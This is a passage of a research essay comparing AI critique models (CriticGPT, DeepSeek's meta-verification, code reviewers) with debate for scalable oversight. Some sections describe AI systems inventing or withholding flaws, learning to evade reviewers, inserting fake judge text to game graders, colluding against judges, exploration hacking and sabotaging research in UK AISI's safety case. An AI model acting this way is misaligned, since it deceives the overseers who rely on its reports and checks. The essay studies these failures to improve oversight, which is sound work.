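All three experiments that isolate the effect of the rebuttal used AI judges, but the clearest gains from debate have been with human judges. Human raters might benefit more from a rebuttal than these models did, because they are slower to check an objection themselves. But they might instead stop reading before they reach it.

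## What goes wrong when nobody answers the critic?

A rater who reads a critique has to decide alone whether it is right. In a debate, the answerer could object, and it might lose if it left a damaging claim unchallenged. Without that reply, the obvious danger is false alarms. But a critic can also do harm by not mentioning a real flaw, especially once raters trust it.

### Flaws that are not there

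When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it acknowledged that raters sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a bug the critic invented, but it didn't say how often. When this happens, the rater marks down a good answer and the reward model learns from the wrong label.

One of the sample critiques that McAleese and colleagues published includes a bad objection that would have been easy to answer. The task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt a given string and one to decrypt it. CriticGPT objected that the first function had no error handling in case the message wasn't a string. The task specified a string, so an answerer could have rebutted this in one turn by quoting the task. CriticGPT also objected, correctly, that the second function returned raw bytes instead of text. A rater who doesn't know the library might believe both objections or neither.

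For now, the main defence against false critiques is the human rater. CriticGPT's contractors often deleted its comments, which left fewer false alarms than CriticGPT produced alone. But people can only delete a false claim if they recognise it. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. When two people compared the same pair of critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. Some of that disagreement is probably a matter of taste, but the agreement rate is not evidence that critiques were much easier to judge than answers.

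Bad critiques can also harm the models that developers train on them. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles by asking trained people to critique video captions written by a model. They found that models learned more from critiques with higher precision and recall. Their procedure also exposed bad critiques, because a model rewrote each caption to follow the critique and the person then checked the result. By contrast, a rater who marks down a program because of a critique never sees the program rewritten to follow it.

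A developer can also have a second model check the critique. Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2 and called it meta-verification. Their critic gave each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and at first only the score affected its reward. A critic could therefore earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

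1. Mathematical experts rated the critic's analyses with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the flaws existed and justified the score.
2. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, lists what is wrong with the critique and rates its quality.
3. They trained the critic further, with the meta-verifier's rating as part of its reward.

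For a critique in the right format, the reward became

reward = (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|) × quality of the critique.

Suppose the experts gave a proof a score of 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove. A critic that also gives it 0, but cites a nonexistent algebra mistake, would have earned 1 under the old rule. If the meta-verifier rates the critique 0, the critic now earns 0.

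The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs kept out of training. But the meta-verifier produced both figures, and the critic had been trained to score well with it, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. New ratings by experts would be a better test. Meta-verification made the critic's explanations more trustworthy but didn't make its scores for the proofs more accurate.

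Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. The critic analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported flaw several times. A report counts if most of the checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets full marks. Experts label the unclear cases, or the researchers discard them. The procedure doesn't check analyses that report no flaw, so it protects good proofs from false alarms but relies on repeated analyses to catch the flaws in bad ones.

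This restores much of the purpose of debate's next move, because the meta-verifier can catch a bad objection before the verdict. Unlike an answerer, it is rewarded for rating critiques accurately and gains nothing by defending the proof, so it is less likely to excuse a real flaw. But it lacks the answerer's information about how the answer was produced. This matters little for proofs, which should contain everything needed to check them. In the online shop example, though, the answerer could point straight to the input check in `handle_order`, while a meta-verifier would have to search the program for it. The critic also can't respond to the meta-verifier, so a mistaken dismissal stands unless other checks outvote it.

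A second model can also make the same mistake repeatedly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* tested an AI that judged all the criticisms of a scientific paper in one conversation. Its early judgments influenced the later ones. For one paper, it rated three criticisms about replication significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while experts consistently rated them only marginally significant. For another, it apparently treated the criticisms as belonging to a different paper, and then misjudged even those that were plainly about the right paper. Starting a new conversation for each criticism should help, but the AI would have to reread the paper every time.

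### Flaws the critic detects but does not mention

A critic can also fail to report a flaw that the underlying model can detect. For example, a model might estimate a 90% chance that a summary contains an error, yet write a critique that mentions only a harmless omission. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this problem by comparing a model's ability to write answers (as a generator), estimate whether an answer has a flaw (as a discriminator), and describe the flaw (as a critic). They trained one model for all three jobs, so they expected that information it could use in one role would also be available in the others.

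To put the abilities on one scale, they measured how much each helped to choose the better of two answers:

- **Generator:** take an answer at random.
- **Discriminator:** take the answer that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critic:** have the model critique both answers, ask a person whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and take the answer with the less severe flaw.

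One of their measures was how often the chosen answer beats a random one from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. A random choice scores 50%. A perfect choice among N answers scores

1 − 1 ÷ (2N),

which is 75% for two answers, because half the time the random answer is the same one and the result is a tie. If the discriminator's choices won 60% of the time and the critic's won 55%, to take invented numbers, the discriminator-critique gap would be 5 points. A positive gap suggests that the model can detect flaws it doesn't manage to explain.

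The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique must name a condition that the answer breaks. It was negative for addition and for a reading-comprehension test, where the critiques were the better guide. Saunders and colleagues had hoped that larger models would close the gap, but it stayed about the same at every size for summaries. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it moved the other way on the reading test.

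There are some plausible reasons for the lack of a clear trend, though the cause wasn't established. Larger models are better at detecting flaws, but they also write answers whose flaws are harder to detect. The discriminator may also rely on clues that no critic could turn into a useful objection, such as the style of a person who tends to write poor summaries. The comparison also favours the critic in one respect, because a person rejects its invalid objections, while nobody corrects the discriminator.

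McAleese and colleagues returned to the question with CriticGPT. Critics often caught planted bugs that the best discriminator had missed, so the researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator doesn't bring out all of a model's knowledge. They left the gap to future work. If they are right, even a critic that matches its discriminator may not report every flaw the model could detect.

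Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes some omissions visible. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested models on questions with faulty premises. In one, Maria had used both "1/4 of a skein" of yarn and "182 yards", two contradictory amounts. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction in its reasoning, but its answer didn't clearly mention it. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini behaved similarly.

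Even a model's written reasoning can leave out an error the model has detected. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. They also found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recovery, and adjusting it changed how well the models detected errors.

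*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models on 4,623 recommendation requests that they should have questioned. For instance, one user asks for a book with a font larger than 12 points, although the catalogue doesn't record font sizes. Nine recent models pointed out the problem in only 54 to 60% of cases, though when they did, they usually identified the cause correctly. The scores count only what the user sees, so the failures include problems that the models never noticed.

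Both tests of faulty premises show that detecting a problem and reporting it are still separate abilities. They don't show how often critics leave out flaws they detect, because the models were asked for something other than a critique, and a model told to report flaws would probably omit fewer of them. None of these studies repeats the 2022 measurement on current models, so it is unclear whether the gap between detecting and reporting has narrowed.

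A simple remedy would be to show the rater the discriminator's estimate next to the critique. If the estimate was high and the critique weak, the rater would know to look harder, though not where. This wouldn't help with flaws that a model can't put into words, which Saunders and colleagues considered a possible core difficulty of alignment.

### Bugs that neither model sees

OpenAI's coder and its code reviewer are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may miss whatever the coder missed. The coder might also learn to write code that passes review whether or not it is correct. This could happen without any plan to deceive, if training rewarded code that draws no objections.

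Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so, as described earlier, they compare the share of comments that developers act on in Codex's code with the share in human-written code.

That comparison could easily miss a shared blind spot. Suppose Codex writes ten bugs, the reviewer comments on six, and developers act on half of those comments. If Codex then learns to write four of the six in a way that the reviewer overlooks, the reviewer comments on only two, and developers may still act on half. The rate stays at 50% while missed bugs double from four to eight. The share of changes that draw a comment would be more useful to track because it would fall in this case, although it would also fall if Codex became a better programmer. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote alone, but Trębacz and colleagues don't give the figure for changes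 written by people.

Their test on known problems is somewhat less reassuring, because the reviewer consistently found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's code. The test can't show whether Codex's bugs are harder for any reviewer to find or this reviewer is worse at finding its own model's bugs.

There is some evidence of self-blindness on other tasks. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), models looked for mistakes in reasoning about audio, including their own reasoning. Only two of the models did better on their own reasoning than on others', and some of the best critics did substantially worse on their own. But this could partly be because strong models make subtler mistakes that any critic would find hard to catch.

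A model's critiques of its own answers can still be useful. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the same model always wrote the answer and the critique, and the critiques helped the judge a great deal in three of the five pairings. The models solved 60–74% of the problems on their own, so a checker that approved every answer would have been right about that often. As checkers, the models gave the right verdict on 76–91% of the answers, so they caught a fair share of their own mistakes.

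How a developer asks for the check also matters. DeepSeek made its proof writer by training its critic further, so the two presumably had much the same mathematical knowledge. But the proof writer still missed errors in its own proofs when it wrote and assessed them in a single response.

Running the same critic repeatedly helps only if its misses are partly random. If each critique has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 64 independent critiques will find it with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. But if the critic can't recognise that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it.

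A better defence is to keep training the critic as the answerer learns to evade it. DeepSeek kept training its critic on proofs whose flaws it could miss in a single attempt. For blind spots the two models have shared from the start, a developer needs a check that doesn't have them, such as a critic from another model family, a set of tests or reports of bugs that reached users.

Debate would not be much better at finding shared blind spots, because both sides are usually copies of one model, and neither copy will mention a bug that neither can see. More turns may not help even when the model knows enough to find the bug. Elasky and colleagues traced most of the errors on their logic puzzles to models adopting the answerer's view of the puzzle, and another copy could do the same.

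Debate has a clearer advantage against evasion, because a critic trained alongside the answerer gets more reward whenever it learns to catch a new trick. But this advantage comes from continuing to train the critic, which developers can also do without letting the answerer reply.

### Trusting the critic too much

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the reviewer "a serious risk", because teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said in a talk that OpenAI had already started to see people do this, although its monitoring suggested the problem was not yet prominent.

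How much this matters depends on what people would have caught without the AI reviewer. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious bug, and a careful colleague would catch 50 of the bugs while the AI would catch 60. If the colleague stays just as careful and the two miss bugs independently, only 20 bugs get through. If the colleague stops looking whenever the AI has no comments, 40 get through, which is still fewer than the 50 that would get through without the AI. But if the AI catches only 30% of a certain type of bug, 70 out of 100 get through when the colleague relies on it this way, and the team would have been safer without it.

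Critiques that find a problem can also have too much influence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is shown the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel out the benefit of involving a person.

A small study of peer review may show a milder version of this. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.1 write a detailed critique of a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four people with relevant backgrounds read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the conference's acceptance threshold and 6 is just above. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

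The shared critique may have anchored the four people, pulling their ratings towards the same point. Wang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. The study can't confirm it, because it used one paper and had no comparison group, and the original reviewers had settled on their ratings after reading the authors' rebuttal. Only two of the four people opened the paper, and both gave it a 5, so their ratings didn't noticeably differ from the rest. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought their work was better for it.

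When the researchers asked ChatGPT to infer a rating from its own critique, it chose 8 and found no problems with the text, although it had found problems in all four human reviews. This is a single case, but it is a reason not to let a critic be the only check on itself.

The larger studies by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, provide much better evidence of over-reliance than four ratings of one paper. In both, raters who saw an AI's conclusions tended to do worse where the AI was wrong, though neither study tested critiques like CriticGPT's.

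Jain and colleagues also found a partial remedy in letting the AI decide the easy cases and giving people only evidence on the rest. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid results that agreed as its confidence. When that share was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict, which left 280 difficult sentences for people to judge. Over the full set, this combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. But the evidence stopped helping raters once they were practised, so a developer would have to keep testing whether it was still useful.

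Raters could also commit to a provisional verdict before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It takes more time because raters must first examine the answer themselves, but it preserves some of the independent checking that a critique tends to replace.

### What a rebuttal could fix

A rebuttal helps most when the critic makes a specific claim that the judge can check against the answerer's reply. It helps little when the problem is something the critic left out.

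| Failure | Could a rebuttal fix it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The critic invents or exaggerates a flaw | Often | The answerer can point to the line or instruction that refutes the claim. |
| The rater believes a bad objection | Partly | The rater sees the other side, but may then doubt good objections too. |
| The critic detects a flaw but doesn't mention it | No | The answerer has no reason to raise it. |
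| Neither model can see the flaw | No | There is no objection to discuss. |
| The answerer has learned to evade the critic | No | The critic needs more training, or the developer needs a different critic. |
| The rater treats a clean review as proof | No | There is no objection to answer. |

The "partly" in the table reflects a trade-off that Jain and colleagues describe in earlier research. Explanations that contrast possible verdicts made people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes, but more likely to reject its good advice.

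Elasky and colleagues found that their critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers, and less often by inventing objections. An answerer has no reason to dispute an approval. Rebuttals would probably have more to correct if the critic were rewarded for getting answers rejected.

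## Why was a critique easier to adopt than a debate?

The best-supported explanation is that developers could train and test a critic on its own, while debate requires training two models against each other without letting them fool the judge. Critics were also easier to adopt because even a weak one was useful and code review was an obvious use for them. Developers have given some of these reasons, but none appears to have explained why it chose critique over debate, so this ranking of causes is partly inference.

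### Training a critic and training debaters

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he called a critique model "the simplest assistant model" and the next step up from RLHF.

Leike also liked that researchers could test a critic by planting flaws in answers and checking whether it found them. The original answer doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the altered version is worse, so the test works even on tasks where experts disagree about the right answer.

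The usual alternative is to give non-experts AI help and have experts check their verdicts. Leike objected that the experts may be wrong, and that the non-experts may know too little to use the help. OpenAI tried this with people who couldn't program, and those people didn't know what to ask the assistant.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a problem with critique too. A critic might learn to write objections that merely sound right, and people who relied on it might then train the next critic to do the same. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and suggested deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the method would catch it. Planting bugs makes a critic easier to test, but the critic can still learn to please the rater.

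In debate training, each model's reward depends on both its opponent and the judge, so more can go wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes preliminary runs in which critiques had no length limit. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which swayed the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. The researchers' blog post about the paper adds that the answerer's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think that with current models, a critic will learn to game the judge unless something restrains it.

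They also tried two shortcuts, and neither worked well. In preliminary runs, they used a ready-made critic that wasn't trained alongside the answerer. This did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse, so a developer probably can't get the benefits of debate training by using an existing critic. In a separate experiment, they trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the right verdict.

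Training without a critic had worse problems, though. When a model judge scored the answers, the answerer learned to insert passages written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained such passages 30% of the way through training. Models can therefore fool the judge in automated grading generally, and debate reduced this problem.

Debate was harder to run. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write better solutions, so training took more steps. One model played both roles, which may have made it worse at each, but using two models would have doubled the memory needed.

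These results date from August 2026, long after developers had adopted critics. They show that debate training is difficult, but not that OpenAI avoided it for this reason in 2022 or 2024. Leike's remarks from 2023 are better evidence of OpenAI's thinking, although they explain the appeal of critique rather than any objection to debate.

### A weak critic is still useful

OpenAI's 2022 critic wrote less helpful critiques than people did, but raters found about 50% more flaws with its help. A critic that catches only one bug in ten can still be useful if its false alarms are easy to dismiss.

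The theory behind debate assumes much more skill, because it predicts that honesty wins when both sides play well. If an honest debater misses the flaw in a false answer, the liar wins and training rewards the lie. Quanta Magazine reports that language models in 2018 were too weak to test the idea, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed lessons from watching people debate. Even in 2023, debates between skilled people helped judges in one experiment, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

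So critics became useful before debaters did, which fits the order of events. But imperfect debate can be useful too. The debaters in Google DeepMind's experiment were far from ideal, and the answerer still became more accurate. Only the theoretical guarantees require near-optimal play. This explanation therefore accounts well for why developers started with critique, but it doesn't explain why they didn't go on to adopt debate.

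### An existing routine

The most direct explanation for the adoption of code reviewers comes from a talk by OpenAI's Maja Trębacz, who described code review as an "established routine that developers use and trust". OpenAI therefore didn't have to impose a completely new safety practice on developers. But they already have firm limits on how much noise they will tolerate, so Trębacz and colleagues refer to an "adoption bar" that the reviewer had to clear.

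CriticGPT fitted into the contractors' work in a similar way, since they could edit its comments instead of writing their own from scratch. McAleese and colleagues also wanted to move beyond what they called the "toy setting" of earlier debate experiments, which mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. They wrote that this setting had been invaluable for early research, but that oversight methods now had to be shown to work on realistic tasks.

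However, a debate would not have been very unfamiliar to either group. OpenAI's raters already compared answers and marked the ones they preferred, so choosing the winner of a debate would have been a modest change. Developers also routinely reply to review comments, and a person who wrote the code can rebut the reviewer before deciding whether to change anything. If an AI agent wrote the code, a company could let the agent reply.

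An existing routine therefore explains why code review was a good place to start, but not why the reviewer makes the final decision on AI-written code. It also can't explain the spread of automated graders, since no person reads their output during training.

### A product that people want

Customers already pay for code reviewers, so a code reviewer can help fund oversight research. Customers also provide data for that research. Trębacz said in the talk that their reactions, and the changes they make after reading a comment, can serve as extra training signals for recursive reward modelling.

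Google DeepMind uses debate only during training, so a customer might get a better model but would never see a debate.

The critic that debate produces would also make a poor product. The DeepMind researchers' blog post compares it to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. It may even lie, as long as this leads the answerer to give correct and well-behaved first answers. The researchers tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. But because it was rewarded for getting answers rejected, it still nitpicked as much as a critic told to attack, and programmers would soon switch off a code reviewer that did this.

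But commercial demand can't explain the original choice, because OpenAI made recursive reward modelling its main direction in 2022 and didn't launch the Codex reviewer until 2025. Demand better explains how quickly code reviewers have spread since then.

### What a debate costs

Suppose a judge reads either a single critique or a four-turn debate consisting of a critique, a rebuttal, a second critique and a second rebuttal. Assume that:

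- each turn is 150 words long, the highest limit that Google DeepMind tested;
- each turn takes one model call, or 28 candidates if the developer uses a search like CriticGPT's;
- a person reads 200 words a minute and spends five minutes checking each turn against the answer.

The reading speed and checking time are rough guesses. The table leaves out the work of writing and reading the answer itself, which is the same either way.

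| | One critique | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls without a search | 1 | 4 |
| Candidates with a search | 28 | 112 |
| Words to read | 150 | 600 |
| Reading time | 45 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Reading and checking time | 5 minutes 45 seconds | 23 minutes |

Reading a debate would add little to the time a review takes. The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read debates of up to 600 words, with three turns of 100 words from each side. That would add two or three minutes to the roughly fifty that OpenAI's contractors spent reviewing an answer.

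Checking could matter much more, but the table may overstate the difference, because a good rebuttal can save the judge time by pointing to the line that settles the question. Trębacz once spent an hour checking a correct comment, and another exchange might have shortened that.

If the judge is a model, no person has to read the critique or debate. Google DeepMind's researchers averaged eight verdicts from the judge for each exchange. At that rate, a critique and its verdicts take 9 model calls, and a four-turn debate and its verdicts take 12, or a third more. The judge also has more text to process in each call when it judges a debate.

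In theory, a judge could read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by how many bits of the debate and the question it has to read. They consider a computation made up of many tiny steps, each of which combines two bits into one:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
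3. The judge reads which step Bob named, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs.

With m steps, the judge has to read at most

log₂(m) + 3 bits.

For a computation of about a million steps, identifying the step takes 20 bits and checking it takes 3, or 23 in total, but Alice has to write down a million results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that any problem an efficient debate can settle needs only a logarithmic number of such bits.

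The proof assumes perfect debaters and steps that the judge can check separately. People usually can't judge one sentence of an argument without reading what comes before it, so a real debate would save the judge less time. But the proof shows that a long debate need not take much of the judge's time, because the debaters can do most of the work.

Developers also spend much more when they expect a clear benefit, as DeepSeek did with its repeated critiques of hard proofs. Cost is therefore a weak explanation on its own. It is more persuasive when combined with the finding that rebuttals seldom improve verdicts, since even a cheap extra turn is wasted if it changes nothing. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest using only an answer, a critique and a verdict as a cheaper method for tasks with checkable answers. But the experiments that isolate the effect of a rebuttal date from 2026, so they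 don't explain why developers chose critique, though they are a reason to keep using it.

### People and timing

Critique may instead have won because the people who might have developed debate moved elsewhere or ran out of time. When OpenAI announced debate in May 2018, Irving and colleagues released a website where people could try it. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Irving now works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. By August 2022, OpenAI had made recursive reward modelling its main direction.

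CriticGPT came from the scalable oversight group within OpenAI's superalignment team. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the month Leike left, and published the CriticGPT paper in June. McAleese and colleagues saw critique as a first step, so the team might well have gone on to longer exchanges if it had survived. Its end could explain why OpenAI went no further, but not why OpenAI started with critique, because the company had chosen its main direction almost two years earlier.

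Google DeepMind kept a team working on debate. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that its Amplified Oversight team spends most of its effort on debate experiments, which they describe only as unpublished research. They write that the company's wider safety group now concentrates more on getting its work into production, citing examples such as monitoring systems for AI agents and tools that detect misuse from a model's internal activity. Having a dedicated team was evidently not enough to get debate into a released model quickly, which suggests that debate is technically difficult.

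The researchers' priorities may also have played a part. Shah and Farquhar write that their group used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate needs, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. A group with those priorities would have been slow to put debate into a product, even if it worked well.

The researchers behind the two methods knew one another's work. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes research that drew on an agenda shared with New York University, and its acknowledgements include Irving, Leike, McAleese and Samuel Arnesen. Arnesen was the lead author of *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, written at New York University in 2024. A Sam Arnesen co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 report on its code reviewer. The name and the field suggest that this is the same person, but a search found no page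 confirming it. If it is, some expertise in debate carried over to OpenAI's critics, though that would not show that OpenAI had considered debate and rejected it.

### Is code a special case?

Critique may look better than debate partly because so much of the evidence comes from code. A programmer can often test a reported bug by running the program, which leaves little for a rebuttal to add. Elasky and colleagues' results, for example, all come from tasks with checkable answers. If a critic objects that an essay is unfair to one side, however, the judge has no such check and may need to hear the reply.

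Even code has qualities that tests can't measure. The DeepMind researchers' examples are whether it is easy to maintain and whether an agent respected what the user wanted instead of just getting the tests to pass. They hope debate will help with tasks like these, and plan to try it. But they warn that a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when no objective answer exists. Debate would then be less reliable in the areas where critique is weakest.

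Arcadia Alignment argues that checkable tasks are the easier test, so if debate training can't help there, it almost certainly won't help on vaguer ones. This seems too strong, because a judge that can verify an objection on its own has less need of a debate. Debate training could therefore fail to help with code and still be useful for essays.

Critique has also worked outside code, most clearly on summaries and mathematical proofs. For creative writing, developers have described graders that follow rubrics and need not list flaws, so neither critique nor debate is clearly the preferred method there. Features specific to code probably explain part of why critique was adopted more than debate, but nobody has measured how much.

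### Is it too early for debate?

Debate may not be necessary yet. It is meant for models whose work people can't judge, and in 2022 OpenAI wrote that most of the tasks customers gave its models weren't very hard for people to supervise. If a judge is nearly as capable as the answerer, a critique that points out the flaw may be all the help the judge needs.

There is some experimental evidence that longer debates help more when the gap between judge and answerer is larger, since a rebuttal helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge but not its ordinary one. However, Elasky and colleagues' weakest judge did not benefit from longer debates, so a larger gap doesn't guarantee that they will help.

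Waiting until debate becomes necessary could also be a mistake. The DeepMind researchers note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try their hardest to win. Models that already had their own goals could collude to fool the judge, so the researchers want to start debate training while models are still too well-behaved to do that. If they are right, debate may no longer work by the time a developer can't judge its models.

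### What debate's advocates want

A critique helps someone find flaws in an answer. Debate's advocates have a more ambitious goal. They want a reason to believe that the answerer is honest even when nobody can check its work. UK AISI outlined a possible reason in its 2025 safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

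In this setting, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research, and the agent might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, where it can do one or two weeks of human work in a run of about twelve hours. It then returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

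UK AISI's argument that the agent won't cause serious harm rests on four claims:

1. **The agent has learned to debate well.** Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by adopting a different strategy.
2. **Debating well requires honesty.** At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. **The agent stays honest in use.** The company keeps holding debates about the agent's work and retraining it on the results, so its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit.
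4. **The remaining errors can't cause a disaster.** The setting is tolerant enough that an agent with this error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim has to hold even if the agent uses every error for sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 2,000 actions between resets and at most 1% of them are wrong, which allows up to 20 bad actions. UK AISI assumes the worst case, in which all 20 belong to one coordinated plan, so the claim holds only if serious harm would take more than 20 bad actions.

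The second claim is difficult to support because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. UK AISI proposes comparing debate with an imaginary process in which the judge considers every possible argument and counterargument. This process would take far too long to run, but a good debate should reach nearly the same verdict by following only one line of argument. Researchers would then have to show that debate matches the imaginary process and that this process usually arrives at the truth.

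Several parts of the case are missing. A model might avoid certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, for example by withholding good counterarguments to keep them hidden from people. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and says nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The case also depends on a solution to the obfuscated-arguments problem and on human judgments without large systematic errors. UK AISI doesn't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument on this basis, and its alignment team has built one of its research agendas around the gaps.

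CriticGPT was not meant to provide such an argument, and its training did not make the answerer more honest. A developer could go further by training a critic and an answerer against each other, as Google DeepMind did. A single critique might then be enough to keep the judge's verdicts accurate, which Elasky and colleagues describe as a prerequisite for UK AISI's case. The case would still need evidence about equilibrium and exploration, which experiments on verdict quality cannot provide.

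This difference in aims probably also slowed the adoption of debate. A developer can tell within weeks whether a code reviewer is useful. Debate's advocates mainly want assurance about future models, and that assurance depends on unfinished research.

### Ranking the explanations

The main reason is that critics are easier to train than debaters. This applies whether a rater, a programmer or another program reads the critique, and experiments have confirmed that debaters are hard to train. Critiques also fit into an existing routine, which is the reason a developer has stated most clearly, but it matters less because it mainly explains code review.

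| Explanation | What developers have said | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A critic is easier to train and test | Leike called it the simplest assistant and valued tests with planted flaws. | Strong, though the evidence on debate training came later |
| 2. A weak critic is already useful | Leike called critique the next step after RLHF. | Strong for starting with critique, weak for stopping there |
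| 3. Critique fits an existing routine | Trębacz gave this reason for using code review. | Strong for code reviewers, weak for automated graders |
| 4. A critic is also a product | Trębacz said that deployment provides training signals. | Moderate for the spread since 2025, weak for the original choice |
| 5. Debate isn't needed yet | OpenAI said in 2022 that people could judge most of its customers' tasks. | Moderate, because rebuttals helped one weakened judge but not another weak judge |
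| 6. Rebuttals add little | No developer has given this as its reason. | Moderate for staying with critique, weak for choosing it |
| 7. Code is a special case | No developer has given this as its reason. | Plausible but unmeasured |
| 8. Debate costs too much | Google DeepMind's researchers list extra training costs. | Weak on its own |
| 9. Staffing and timing decided it | No developer has given this as its reason. | Weak, because Google DeepMind kept a debate team |
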